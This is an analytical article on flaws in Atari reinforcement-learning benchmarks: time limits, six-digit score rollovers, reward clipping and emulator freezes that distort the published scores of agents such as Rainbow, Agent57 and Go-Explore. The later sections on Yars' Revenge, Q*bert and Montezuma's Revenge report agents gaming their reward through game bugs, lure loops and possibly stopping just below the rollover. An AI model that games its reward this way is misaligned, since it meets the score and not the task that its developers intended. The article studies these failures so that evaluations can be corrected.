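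| Training frames | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 30-minute score / 5-minute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 101,945 | 261,697 | 2.6 |
| 50 million | 118,844 | 788,006 | 6.6 |
| 100 million | 125,696 | 817,118 | 6.5 |
| 200 million | 130,475 | 839,433 | 6.4 |

Between 10 and 50 million frames, the five-minute score rose by only 17%, while the 30-minute score tripled. The agent had evidently learned to survive much longer, which the five-minute score mostly didn't reflect. Once the agent was surviving for the full half hour, surviving longer couldn't raise the 30-minute score either, and another 150 million frames of training added less than 7%.

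### Whether the strong agents all hit the same ceiling

Toromanoff and colleagues argue that the 30-minute limit has made some games useless for comparing agents. They say that on Atlantis and Video Pinball, three strong agents have almost exactly the same published scores: Rainbow, Ape-X (which learns from many copies of the game at once) and IQN (which predicts a spread of possible future points instead of one average). They say this is because all three reach the time limit with the highest score possible in 30 minutes, leaving only minor variations between them.

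The original Rainbow scored 826,659.5 on Atlantis with no-op starts, and the retrained one came within 4% of that despite stricter training conditions. Agents of this kind seem to survive to the limit routinely, but they may not score as much as possible before reaching it.

In Hessel and colleagues' human-starts results, Rainbow scored 814,684 on Atlantis, and A3C, an older agent, scored 911,091. Machado and colleagues' plain DQN averaged 291,135 after 100 million frames of training. According to Toromanoff's team, Machado's games lasted at most five minutes. If so, DQN scored at least 58,000 points per minute, more than twice as fast as the retrained Rainbow.

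Later agents also scored far higher than Rainbow. *Agent57* (2020) lists 1,660,722 points for a version of R2D2, an agent with a memory of earlier screens, and 1,674,767 for MuZero, which plans ahead with a learned model of the game. MEME, the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), reached 1,669,226. If all three played under the usual 30-minute limit, they scored about 55,000 to 56,000 points per minute, close to the rate of Machado's DQN. The scores of these three quite different agents are within 1% of each other, which suggests a ceiling, but one about twice as high as Rainbow's score.

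Rainbow could apparently defend the city indefinitely, but it scored points at half the possible rate. Reward clipping may partly explain this. Ships in Atlantis are worth different amounts, but clipped rewards don't train an agent to prefer the valuable ones, so two such agents could shoot down the same number of ships and get very different scores. Machado's DQN was also trained on clipped rewards, so it may have found a higher-scoring way of shooting by chance. After 200 million frames, its average score had dropped to 232,443, with a spread of 128,678, which suggests that its training runs produced quite different ways of playing.

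The claim of near-identical scores does not hold on Video Pinball, even for the team's own two agents. Rainbow averaged 656,572 points in 30 minutes, 41% more than Rainbow-IQN's 465,420. Both scored at least six times as many points in 30 minutes as in five, so early deaths are unlikely to explain the gap. Agents that survive to the time limit can still differ in how fast they score.

### Atlantis scores that do not fit the limit

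If an agent's score depends on the time allowed, a mistake about that time produces a wrong score. Toromanoff and colleagues suspect such a mistake in the best Atlantis score they knew of, the 2,311,815 points that Schulman and colleagues reported for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training method. Toromanoff's team calls the score "almost certainly wrong" because it seems impossible to reach in 30 minutes.

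To score 2,311,815 points in a 30-minute game, PPO would need 77,061 points per minute, 2.7 times the rate of the retrained Rainbow. The later scores of nearly 1.7 million weaken the argument against PPO's score somewhat, since they would also have looked impossible next to Rainbow's. But PPO's score is still 38% higher than those, so the doubt remains reasonable. The most natural explanation is that PPO's games lasted longer. An agent would need 81 minutes to reach PPO's score at Rainbow's pace, and about 41 at MuZero's. If PPO's games did last longer, the points may be real, and the mistake is comparing them with scores from 30-minute games.

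The same question arises for two even higher scores. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists 3,803,000 and 3,837,300 points for two versions of an agent named GDI. Reaching either score in 30 minutes would take roughly 127,000 points per minute, more than double the rate of the other leading agents. GDI may have found a much faster way to score, but it seems more likely that its games ran longer.

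C51 was the first of the agents that predict a distribution of future points, and it later became one of Rainbow's six components. Toromanoff's team say that the C51 paper contained the same mistake and reported wrong results, which its researchers corrected with an erratum in a later version. A reader could hardly have spotted the problem from the scores alone, because a results table doesn't show whether six times the points came from a better agent or a longer game.

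### Asterix: what happens at a million points

In Asterix, the score counter sets the limit because it has six digits and cannot show a million. The player moves a character among objects that drift across the screen. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), most of the objects earn points, but touching a lyre costs one of the player's three lives.

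The ALE works out the reward from the change in the score, which causes trouble when the counter runs out of digits:

1. The counter stands at 999,950, and the agent collects an object worth 100 points.
2. The agent has now earned 1,000,050 points, but the counter shows only the last six digits, 000,050.
3. The ALE subtracts the old score from the new one and reports a reward of 50 − 999,950 = −999,900.
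4. The test adds this reward to the agent's total, which drops from 999,950 to 50. The game goes on, and the agent starts collecting points again from there.

This is a rollover. Toromanoff and colleagues noticed it because the scores of their first Rainbow agent on Asterix climbed to a million and then collapsed to seemingly random values below that, even though the agent was playing almost perfectly and passing a million many times before it lost its last life. Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source software, lists a bug report titled "Bug when reaching max score in asterix" from a user named marintoro, presumably Toromanoff. The team also found rollovers in Video Pinball and Defender.

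A rollover can put a weaker agent ahead of a stronger one. Suppose that two agents play three games each:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent, points earned | 650,000 | 700,000 | 750,000 | 700,000 |
| Weaker agent, recorded score | 650,000 | 700,000 | 750,000 | 700,000 |
| Stronger agent, points earned | 1,050,000 | 1,300,000 | 2,200,000 | 1,516,667 |
| Stronger agent, recorded score | 50,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 183,333 |

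The stronger agent earns more than twice as many points, but its recorded score is only about a quarter as high. If it improved further, its recorded score might go up or down. When an agent passes a million several times in most games, the counter stops at a more or less random value, and the recorded scores average around 500,000 however well the agent plays.

Rainbow's published score on Asterix is 428,200, averaged over 200 games. Toromanoff's team see signs of the counter rolling over in its training curve, which climbs to a million and then varies randomly. If every game had ended at a random position on the counter, the average would typically miss 500,000 by only about 20,000. Rainbow's average is much further below 500,000 than that, so some of its games probably ended before the first rollover. The number of points it really earned per game can't be recovered from the average.

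### What the agent learns from a rollover

Rainbow, like DQN, trains on clipped rewards, so the −999,900 from a rollover becomes −1. If each object is worth 100 points, the agent gets one −1 for about every ten thousand rewards of +1. Skipping the next few objects would lose more reward than the −1 does, so the agent keeps collecting. This is the right decision in the game, but it ruins the recorded score.

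An agent that trains on full rewards faces a loss of nearly a million points. With DQN's discount, a million-point loss counts as 118 points when it is a minute away, about 10,900 at half a minute and about 221,000 at ten seconds. The agent cannot collect enough objects in those last seconds to make up for it. Its best option is to stop scoring just short of a million and either dodge everything until time runs out or let itself die. It could learn when to stop from the on-screen counter.

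Some later results look very much like this. *Agent57* lists the following averages:

| Agent | Asterix | Video Pinball |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 (Bandit version) | 999,354 | 999,646 |
| MuZero | 998,425 | 981,792 |
| Agent57 | 991,384 | 992,341 |

If the counter rolls over normally, no game can have a recorded score above 999,999. An agent that averages 999,354 must therefore end nearly every game just below a million, which would be very unlikely if it were rolling the counter over and dying at random points. The *Review* lists a score of exactly 999,999 on Asterix for one version of GDI. Some agents also score near a million on Yars' Revenge, but how they do so is a separate question.

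R2D2 may not have learned to stop, since software that held the total at its maximum instead of letting it restart would produce similar averages. In either case, R2D2's score of 999,354 is poor evidence that it plays Asterix better than Rainbow, which scored 428,200. Rainbow may have earned more points in many of its games but lost them when the total restarted.

MEME's results are harder to interpret. Between 200 million and a billion frames of training, its score fell from 861,781 to 769,804 on Asterix and from 778,531 to 617,641 on Video Pinball. On Atlantis, where the counter can go well above a million, its score rose from 1,535,634 to 1,669,226. Rollovers could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary instability in training. Rainbow-IQN's score on Video Pinball also fell with more training, from 122,030 at 50 million frames to 76,587 at 200 million, even though its five-minute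 games ended far below a million on average.

Researchers can correct for rollovers fairly easily by checking individual rewards. Toromanoff and colleagues found no genuine reward below −1,000 in any of the 61 games they tested, so they recommend ignoring any larger loss as a probable rollover. In the example above, ignoring the −999,900 would leave the total only 100 points too low. The team could not have obtained its unlimited score of 2,197,678 for Rainbow on Video Pinball without some such correction. Likewise, someone must have counted how often the score passed a million to establish the human record of more than 89 million.

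### What endless play shows

Surviving for 100 hours is an achievement, even if the final score is arbitrary. Rainbow would earn about 175 million points on Atlantis in that time if it kept up the rate of its last 25 minutes in the half-hour test. The test used sticky actions, so the agent must be responding to the ships as they appear. It is harder to say how demanding this is, because once an agent can handle every kind of attack in the game, another hour mostly repeats the same problem.

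Whether an agent reaches that point can distinguish it from another agent more clearly than any score. On Asteroids, Rainbow-IQN achieved endless play in all five of its training runs, and Rainbow in none. Rainbow averaged 1,717 points at every time limit, which means it died within the first five minutes. The longer limit shows a difference in skill here, but an unlimited score can't sensibly measure how large it is.

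Endless play does not always mean fast scoring. On Defender, Rainbow averaged 3,705 points per minute in the first five minutes but only 498 per minute in the next 25. It may have learned to stay alive while scoring slowly, or many of its games may have ended early while others continued. At the slower pace, reaching Defender's rollover at a million points would take more than 30 hours, so an agent like this would never reach it in a half-hour test.

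How long an agent survives also depends on how it was trained and tested. The retrained Rainbow scored 29,269 on Asterix at all three time limits, so its games ended within five minutes. The original Rainbow scored 428,200 without sticky actions and with a training signal for each lost life. Its near-perfect play may have relied on those easier conditions. But on Atlantis, the retrained agent survived under the stricter rules.

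When two agents can both survive indefinitely, their ranking can depend entirely on the time limit. On Atlantis, Rainbow-IQN leads Rainbow by 0.8% after five minutes, Rainbow leads by 2.3% after thirty, and they tie without a limit. Toromanoff's team trained each agent only once on Atlantis, which they left out of their repeated runs because it was too simple, so neither lead is good evidence that one agent plays better.

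## Yars' Revenge: from below the human score to almost a million points

On Yars' Revenge, a shooting game from 1982, five agents average between 997,642 and 999,807 points. Strong agents also finish just short of a million on Asterix and Video Pinball. Random button-pressing scores 3,093 on Yars' Revenge, about 6% of the human reference score of 54,577, so every agent starts its training far below the human. Several well-known agents scored no more than two or three times the human score.

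### How the game awards points

The player flies an insect called a Yar. Its enemy, the Qotile, sits at the right edge of the screen behind a shield of small cells. According to Atari's manual for *Yars' Revenge*, the player shoots or eats a path through the shield and then destroys the Qotile with the Zorlon Cannon. Eating a cell or touching the Qotile calls up the cannon, a fireball that appears at the left edge and moves up and down with the Yar. The player lines it up with the Qotile, fires, and must then move out of its path, because the shot also kills the Yar.

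The Qotile sends out guided Destroyer Missiles one at a time. It sometimes turns into a Swirl, a pinwheel that winds up and then rushes at the Yar. The Neutral Zone, a glittering band down the middle of the screen, protects the Yar from missiles but not from Swirls, and the Yar cannot fire while inside it. A magazine guide, *Yars’ Revenge* (1982), describes dodging the missile as a new player's first task.

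| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Shoot a shield cell | 69 |
| Eat a shield cell | 169 |
| Destroy the Qotile | 1,000 |
| Destroy a Swirl before it takes off | 2,000 |
| Destroy a Swirl in mid-air | 6,000 and an extra life |

Atari describes destroying the Qotile as the primary objective and scoring points as the secondary one. An agent is rewarded only for points, and hitting a Swirl in mid-air scores as many points as destroying six Qotiles.

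The extra life probably matters even more than the 6,000 points. A player starts with four lives. If the player hits *r* Swirls in mid-air for each life lost, the game lasts 4 / (1 − *r*) lives on average when *r* is below 1. That is 8 lives when *r* is 0.5 and 40 when it is 0.9. If *r* is above 1, the player gains lives faster than they lose them, and the game may never end. A fairly small improvement in hitting Swirls could therefore raise a moderate score enormously.

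The difficulty depends on the score. At 70,000 points, Swirls become three times as frequent and sometimes launch without warning. At 150,000 they return to their normal frequency but stay in the air and chase the Yar, and at 230,000 they become three times as frequent again. The manual lists no changes after that. The human reference score of 54,577 is below the first threshold, while an agent that reaches a million earns more than three quarters of its points after the last one. More frequent Swirls also give an agent more chances to score 6,000 points, so the harder stages may benefit an agent that can hit them.

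The cartridge also has several variations. The manual recommends the simplest, Game 0, for young children because its missile is slow. The list of Atari settings in *Agent57* doesn't include the variation, so it is unclear how hard a version these agents mastered.

### Scores from 84,000 to 999,807

*An Entropy Regularization Free Mechanism for Policy-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists scores for Rainbow, IMPALA and LASER after 200 million frames of training. Rainbow is the DQN successor from the Atlantis results, IMPALA learns from many copies of the game in parallel, and LASER adds a store of past experience to IMPALA's approach. The other scores come from *Agent57*, and all except MuZero's are from that paper's own runs.

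| Player | Agent first published | Average score | Human-normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | | 3,093 | 0% |
| Human reference | | 54,577 | 100% |
| IMPALA | 2018 | 84,231 | 158% |
| Rainbow | 2017 | 102,557 | 193% |
| LASER | 2020 | 166,292 | 317% |
| MuZero | 2019 | 553,311 | 1,069% |
| NGU | 2020 | 997,642 | 1,932% |
| R2D2 (Retrace) | 2020 | 998,474 | 1,933% |
| Agent57 | 2020 | 998,532 | 1,933% |
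| R2D2 | 2018 | 999,749 | 1,936% |
| R2D2 (Bandit) | 2020 | 999,807 | 1,936% |

For Agent57, the calculation is

100 × (998,532.4 − 3,092.9) / (54,576.9 − 3,092.9) = 1,933%

The plain ratio of Agent57's score to the human's is 18.3, so the percentage gives a fair impression of the two scores. On Video Pinball, Agent57 averaged 992,341, slightly less than on Yars' Revenge, but its percentage there is much higher with any of the published references:

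| Game and references | Human lead over random play | Agent57's percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Yars' Revenge | 51,484 | 1,933% |
| Video Pinball, with a random score of 0 | 17,668 | 5,617% |
| Video Pinball, references of Toromanoff and colleagues | 1,947 | 50,162% |
| Video Pinball, references of Mnih and colleagues | 1,041 | 93,791% |

The Yars' Revenge percentage is far less sensitive to errors in the human and random scores. Raising or lowering the human score by 1,000 points changes the percentage by only about 2%. Replacing the random score with zero, which appears to be the mistake made on Video Pinball, would only lower it to 1,830%.

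The human reference score is uncertain. Yars' Revenge was not among the 49 games in the 2015 DQN test, so its reference score comes from a later set. The human score for Enduro in that set is 860.5, nearly three times the five-minute score from 2015, which suggests that the games were longer. *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) lists a lower human score for Yars' Revenge, 47,135.2, which would raise Agent57's result to 2,260%. It also lists 740.2 for Enduro, the score Nair and colleagues used with human starts, so its lower Yars' Revenge score may come from the same kind of test.

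Agent57's result on this game, 1,933.49%, is also its median over all 57 games. The same is true of R2D2, at 1,935.86%. Both agents' most quoted summary figures therefore depend on a score that seems to have reached a ceiling.

### What R2D2 and Agent57 add to DQN

*Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, by Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, introduced R2D2 (Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN). R2D2 is a DQN-style agent with a recurrent network, which carries a summary of what it has seen from one screen to the next. Many copies of the agent play at once and send their experience to a shared store, and a central learner trains mostly on the sequences it predicted worst. The summaries saved with an old sequence come from an older version of the network and no longer quite fit the current one. Kapturowski and colleagues studied this mismatch and developed a training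 procedure that reduces the harm it does.

Memory could plausibly help on Yars' Revenge. According to the manual, the Qotile's changing colors warn the player of the next Swirl. DQN's four screens cover only about a quarter of a second, while a recurrent network can follow a longer sequence of changes. However, these agents see the color changes only as changes in brightness.

Agent57 builds on R2D2 through an agent called Never Give Up, or NGU. NGU adds a reward for novelty, which is high when a screen looks unlike those earlier in the same game and unlike those from the rest of training. The total reward is

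total reward = game points + β × novelty

where β ranges from 0, for play that ignores novelty, to 0.3. One network learns 32 ways of playing, each with its own β and its own discount. Agent57 makes three changes to this:

- It estimates future points and future novelty with separate networks.
- It chooses among the 32 ways of playing according to which have recently scored well, where NGU picks one at random.
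- It trains on sequences of 160 decisions instead of 80.

The researchers tested these parts by adding or removing them on ten difficult games, which did not include Yars' Revenge. Some effects were large. On Solaris, for example, doubling the sequence length raised the score of R2D2 (Retrace), a version of R2D2 with a different learning rule, from 6,566 to 52,501. But these results don't establish which parts matter on other games, such as Yars' Revenge.

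Comparing the complete agents is a rough substitute, and it suggests that Yars' Revenge doesn't require special exploration. R2D2 averages 999,749 with no novelty reward and no choice of playing style, while NGU, which has the novelty reward, has the lowest average of the five agents. This makes sense because random play already earns as many points as shooting 45 cells, and an agent quickly finds out that shooting earns points.

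All five agents combine a recurrent memory with full-size rewards, a longer horizon than DQN's and a great deal of experience. Any of these could explain the jump from 100,000 points to a million, and this comparison cannot separate their effects. The comparison could also hide a benefit from exploration, since two agents that reach the ceiling get nearly the same score even if one learned much faster.

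### Rewards at their full size

Rainbow trains on clipped rewards, so it gets +1 for shooting a cell and +1 for hitting a Swirl in mid-air, although the Swirl is worth 87 times as many points. With clipped rewards, the Swirl's only advantage over a cell is the extra life it gives.

Toromanoff and colleagues use Bowling to show how clipping hides the size of rewards. A perfect game earns one large reward of 300 points, which clipping reduces to +1. Knocking the pins down a few at a time earns more separate rewards, so an agent trained with clipping learns to avoid strikes and spares and gets a low score.

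Simply removing the clipping can make training unstable, because the estimates then range from a few points to hundreds of thousands. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, solved this by leaving the rewards alone and shrinking the estimates. Their function is

h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz

where z is a number of points, and ε is 0.001 in Agent57. A million points becomes about 1,999. The agent learns in four steps:

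1. Take the network's estimate for the next screen and convert it back into points with the inverse of h.
2. Multiply the result by the discount.
3. Add the reward at its full size.
4. Apply h to the total, and move the network's old estimate towards the result.

Suppose that an agent expects 10,000 points from the next screen onwards and has a discount of 0.997. Those points are worth 9,970 now. The table shows the target for its estimate after several events:

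| Event | Change in score | Clipped reward | Target with full rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots a cell | 69 | +1 | 109.2 |
| Destroys the Qotile | 1,000 | +1 | 114.7 |
| Hits a Swirl in mid-air | 6,000 | +1 | 141.3 |
| Rolls the counter over | about −1,000,000 | −1 | −1,984.0 |

The function compresses the differences but keeps their order, so the agent can learn that a Swirl is worth more than a cell and that a rollover is very bad.

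The Bowling scores suggest that full rewards help, but only with enough training. Agent57 averages 251 points there, well above the human reference of 160.7. But *Human-level Atari 200x faster* reports that Agent57 scores just 34 after its first billion frames, not much better than the random score of 23. Pohlen and colleagues' agent beat the average human on 40 of 42 games, but it combined full rewards with human demonstrations and a longer horizon, so its result does not isolate the effect of the rewards either.

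### A longer horizon and far more practice

The discount determines how far ahead an agent's estimates effectively look. At 15 decisions per second, a point one minute away keeps this much of its value:

| Discount | Example | Value of a point one minute away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | DQN | 0.01% |
| 0.997 | a middle setting in Agent57 | 6.7% |
| 0.999 | Pohlen and colleagues | 41% |
| 0.9999 | the longest setting in Agent57 | 91% |

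With DQN's discount, an extra life would give an agent almost no benefit, as with the extra ball in Video Pinball. On Skiing, where the reward comes only at the end of the run, a fixed discount of 0.9999 improved R2D2 (Retrace) from −14,576 to −4,596, close to the human score of −4,337. The same discount made training unstable when the researchers used it on every game, so Agent57 sets its discount separately for each one.

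The agents also had very different amounts of practice. The first three in the score table had 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* reports Agent57's scores up to 90 billion frames, which is more than 47 years of play. After one billion frames, five times as many as Rainbow had, Agent57 scored 3,094 on Alien and 2,778 on Asterix, still below the human reference on both. By 90 billion frames, its scores had risen to 252,890 on Alien and 763,477 on Asterix.

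A better method may not need that much practice. Fan and Xiao (2022) claim in *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* that their GDI agents perform comparably to Agent57 with 500 times less data. The claim holds for the mean over all games, but GDI's median of 1,146% is well below Agent57's 1,933%.

### Why the scores stop just short of a million

To reach a million points in the 30 minutes allowed, an agent must score about 33,300 points per minute, or hit a Swirl in mid-air every 11 seconds if it scores in no other way. But the time limit is very unlikely to explain why five agents finish within 0.25% of each other. On Atlantis, where scores can pass a million, the same five agents score between 1.53 and 1.66 million.

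A six-digit score counter is a more likely cause. Toromanoff and colleagues did not list Yars' Revenge among the games with rollovers, but an agent at Rainbow's level would rarely if ever get near a million points, so they may never have had the chance to see a rollover. The human record of about 15 million points suggests that the game continues past a million.

If the counter does roll over, R2D2 may have learned to stop before it does. No published experiment appears to have tested this hypothesis, but the scores fit it well. R2D2's average, which covers 50 games in each of three training runs, is 250 points below 999,999, less than the score for shooting four cells. The total shortfall across those 150 games is about 37,600 points, so if no game can have a recorded score above 999,999, even the worst game ended above 962,000.

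Stopping that precisely would take some skill. The manual's diagram of the playfield shows no score, so the agent would probably have to keep track of its total. Agent57's recurrent memory makes this possible, and its network also receives the previous reward with each screen. The Neutral Zone would be a good place to wait for time to run out, since the Yar cannot fire there and so cannot shoot another cell by accident.

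A score counter that stops at its maximum could also explain these results. On Seaquest, R2D2 and several other agents average exactly 999,999 with no variation, which looks like the effect of such a counter. If Yars' Revenge had the same kind of counter, an agent that reached the maximum in every game would also average exactly 999,999. The five averages are between 192 and 2,357 points lower, which favors the explanation that the agents stop by themselves. But a few early deaths among games that reached a fixed maximum could produce the same averages.

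The way the researchers chose the scores also makes the agents look better. They tracked each agent's 50-game average throughout training and reported the highest value. A single rollover to near zero would lower that average by about 20,000 points, so the reported value tends to come from a period without such accidents. R2D2 could evidently play 50 games without one, but it may not have done so reliably.

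MuZero's score of 553,311 is even harder to interpret. MuZero may have played this game less well, or rollovers may have distorted its average, as apparently happened to Rainbow's on Asterix.

### The fault that freezes the game

Yars' Revenge sometimes freezes in the ALE. Toromanoff and colleagues discovered this by chance when they removed the time limit. The game stopped giving rewards but did not end, even after more than 20 hours of random actions. This happened consistently on Battle Zone and less often on Yars' Revenge, and they attribute it to a bug in the emulator. One unnoticed freeze was enough to damage an agent's whole training. To prevent this, they end any game in which the agent has gone five minutes without a reward.

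A hidden feature of the cartridge might cause the freeze. According to Atarimania's *Yars' Revenge* page, a player who hits a Swirl in mid-air and then sits on the right part of a black line behind the explosion will stop the game and see the letters HSWWSH, for its designer, Howard Scott Warshaw. An agent that hits many Swirls would get many chances to do this by accident. No source links the feature to the freeze, but a picture of the frozen screen would show whether the letters are there.

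With a 30-minute limit, an agent that freezes the game loses only the rest of that game. If its score is just below a million, the freeze could even help, because the score could no longer roll over. There is no evidence that any agent learned to freeze the game on purpose, though it is possible in principle. The near-million scores on other games make a general cause, such as the score counter, more likely.

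### Skill or exploit

No published study seems to have examined how these agents play Yars' Revenge, and the scores alone don't show whether the agents play skillfully or use an exploit. *Agent57* provides one example video per game, but one playthrough is too little to establish what an agent usually does.

Skilled play is a straightforward explanation for the score. An agent that dodges missiles, reads the warning signs and hits Swirls in mid-air would gain points and lives quickly, as the scoring chart encourages. An exploit is also possible, such as a safe position where the agent can collect points while the enemy's attacks miss. Agents of this family do learn to prolong games. On James Bond, *Agent57* reports that R2D2 (Retrace) completes the game with about 30,000 points, while R2D2 (Bandit), which can choose a longer horizon, delays the ending and collects about 140,000.

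A record of the individual rewards would settle much of this, because each way of scoring has its own value. Thousands of 69s and 169s would mean that the agent scores mainly from the shield, and a long series of 6,000s would mean that it scores mainly from Swirls. The timing of the last reward would show whether it stops below a million and waits. To test whether it stops because of the rollover, researchers could train a second agent without the large negative reward and see whether it keeps scoring past a million.

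## Q*bert and Montezuma's Revenge: points from program errors

Unlike on Yars' Revenge, researchers examined how their agents played Q\*bert and Montezuma's Revenge, and found that some scored points through errors in the program. Others exploited the game in equally odd ways that the rules permit. A person could in principle copy those exploits, but a bug may exist only in the emulator.

### Luring enemies on Q\*bert

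In Q\*bert, the player hops diagonally between the cubes of a pyramid. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) explains that landing on a cube changes its color, and that the player finishes the stage by changing every cube to a target color. The player has three lives and loses one by touching a purple enemy.

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on this game with an evolution strategy, which improves a network by random variation and selection instead of estimating future points. One round of training works like this:

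1. Make 798 copies of the network and add random noise to the 1.7 million numbers that determine its behavior.
2. Let each copy play one game.
3. Rank the copies by their total points and keep the best 50.
4. Move the original network towards a weighted average of those 50, with the most weight on the best.

One agent trained this way collects some points at the start and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until an enemy is right next to it and jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies too. The agent loses a life, but the kill earns enough points for an extra life, so it can keep repeating the cycle. Chrabaszcz and his co-workers don't report a score for this behavior or how many training runs produced it.

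Luring is an exploit that relies on three rules: the enemy chases the player, its death earns points, and points earn extra lives. Each rule seems to work as intended, and the agent can keep luring enemies to their deaths for points only because the three apply together.

Whether an agent can learn this depends on whether its training games continue after it loses a life. According to Toromanoff and colleagues, DQN and Rainbow treat the loss of the first life as the end of a training game. For such an agent, jumping off the pyramid means giving up all future points. Chrabaszcz's team let training games continue after a death so that agents could learn strategies that span several lives.

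### A million points without a second level

Another agent finishes the first level and then hops around, seemingly at random. The platforms start to blink and the score quickly rises to nearly a million, but the game doesn't move on to the second level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues call this an "in-game bug" and say they don't know why it happens.

They trained three agents with the same settings and tested each over 30 games. The table converts the averages into human-normalized scores using the reference scores in *Principled Exploration via Optimistic Bootstrapping and Backward Induction* (2021), which are 163.9 for random play and 13,455 for the human.

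| Training run | Average score | Standard deviation | Human-normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 | 433,050 | 1,979% |
| Middle | 16,673 | 6 | 124% |
| Worst | 5,137 | 4,094 | 37% |

The best agent got a low score in 22 of its 30 games and triggered the bug in the other eight, so its average of twenty times the human level does not describe a typical game. The average and the standard deviation both fit eight games at roughly 970,000 points and 22 at a few thousand. A game with the bug would score above 7,000% of the human level, while the median game would be one of the low-scoring ones.

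*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about evolutionary methods, reports that the bug makes the score counter roll over many times before the game reaches its time limit. This is hard to reconcile with the published average, because the eight games would almost never average more than 900,000 if the counter rolled over as it does on Asterix. The original paper implies that the score was set by the time limit of 25,000 decisions, or about 28 minutes, which fits the average better.

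It is unclear whether the fault lies in the game or the emulator. Silicon UK's *‘Evolutionary’ AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q\*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive* places it in the version of the code used for the trials, which could mean either. The anecdote collection notes that even Q\*bert's original developers didn't know about the bug, but they had worked on a different version of the game, so their surprise is weak evidence about whether the Atari cartridge contains it.

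### The key that comes back

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player searches a series of rooms for keys and treasure while avoiding traps and enemies. According to Salimans and Chen's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps, which helps explain why DQN scored 0% on the game.

Salimans and Chen recorded themselves playing one game, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. They first started the agent near the end of this recording. Whenever at least a fifth of its attempts from a starting point matched the recorded score, they moved that point back a little, until the agent was playing from the beginning. The agent scored 74,500 points, compared with 71,500 in the recording.

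At 4 minutes and 25 seconds into the agent's published game, enough time has passed for a key to reappear, and the agent takes a different route from the recording. Salimans and Chen hadn't known that keys could reappear. They call it a feature of the game and report the score without correction. They attribute the higher score to extra diamonds, so it is unclear how much the key contributed.

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, agree that the reappearing key is a feature, because some levels require the player to take the first room's key more than once. Some of their highest-scoring agents rely on it heavily, walking back and forth between the first room and the one next to it until the key returns instead of fetching keys from distant rooms. This seems to be a legitimate shortcut, and it sometimes lets them finish a level faster. Their agents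 averaged 196,312 points over ten sets of training runs, and the best set averaged 263,111.

### The treasure room that never closes

Each level of Montezuma's Revenge ends in a treasure room, where the player can collect gems for a while before the game moves on. A specific sequence of actions triggers a bug that keeps the player in the room indefinitely, while gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing.

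Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, found that their search method ran into this bug repeatedly. Go-Explore saves game positions in an archive, returns to a promising one, and takes random actions from there, all without a neural network. It then trains a network on the best action sequences it found, using a version of Salimans and Chen's method.

Of 100 searches, 57 finished the first level, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring sequence used the treasure-room bug. The team removed every sequence that triggered the bug and trained networks on the best of the rest. These networks averaged 43,763 points. The searches had averaged 57,439, but that figure comes from a deterministic game and from before the team removed those sequences, so it isn't a fair score for the method.

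People who know the game already knew about this bug, called the "treasure room curse". Ecoffet's team cite Atari Compendium's list of hidden features for it. This makes the cartridge a more likely source of the error than the ALE.

A second version of Go-Explore used extra information, including the agent's position, the room and the level, to organize its archive. Its networks averaged 666,474 points, and the best game reached 18,003,200. Such figures naturally raise the suspicion that the bug had crept back in. The number of completed levels provides a check:

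| | Points | Levels completed | Points per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences used for training | 35,200 to 51,900 | 3 | 11,700 to 17,300 |
| Average of the trained networks | 666,474 | 49.7 | 13,400 |
| Best game | 18,003,200 | 1,441 | 12,500 |

These agents earned about as many points per level as the sequences they learned from, whereas an agent stuck in a treasure room would earn far more. Their high totals must therefore come mostly from finishing many levels. The play was less varied than the number of levels suggests, because the levels after the third are nearly identical.

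### A loop in the middle room

Mhammedi and Cohan found another bug, which they say no one had documented before, in a room with a torch and a rolling skull. If the player jumps left off a rope and touches the skull's platform while carrying a key, the key disappears and the game awards points for it. An agent can then go back to the first room, wait for a new key, and do it again. The new key is a legitimate feature of the game, but combined with the bug it lets the agent collect points endlessly.

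Their search method makes such a loop especially harmful. It runs 128 copies of the game in four groups, and in every round it finds the copy with the most points. Any group whose best score is lower restarts from that copy's position. Once one copy found the loop, it would keep outscoring the others, and the other groups would keep restarting from a position inside the loop, so no group would get any further in the game.

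The team therefore check every reward during the search. They compare a small patch of the screen with stored pictures of the middle room, then look for a burst of movement near the rope in the last four frames. If both checks are positive, the program treats that copy as dead and replaces it. Training after the search uses the game's ordinary rewards without this check, so an agent could in principle rediscover the loop during training.

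### How the same habit holds a score down

A bug can also lower a score. *First return, then explore* (2020), a later paper on Go-Explore, describes a bug in the ALE's version of Montezuma's Revenge that prevents a player on their last life from leaving the treasure room for the next level. The original game doesn't have this bug. One version of Go-Explore had learned to sacrifice lives because dying didn't reduce its score and was a quick way to get past a hazard or back to a room's entrance. It often reached the treasure room on its last life and got stuck. The team fixed this by ending each game at the first death, so that sacrificing a life was no longer useful.

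This can happen without a bug. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agents trained by Chrabaszcz and colleagues dive to the bottom, shoot left and right, and soon run out of oxygen. Even the best averaged only 2,850 points, about 14% of the human level. Training probably didn't get past this strategy because it earns far more than random play. Small changes to the network mostly lower the score, and the agent would have to give up its easy points for a while to learn to surface.

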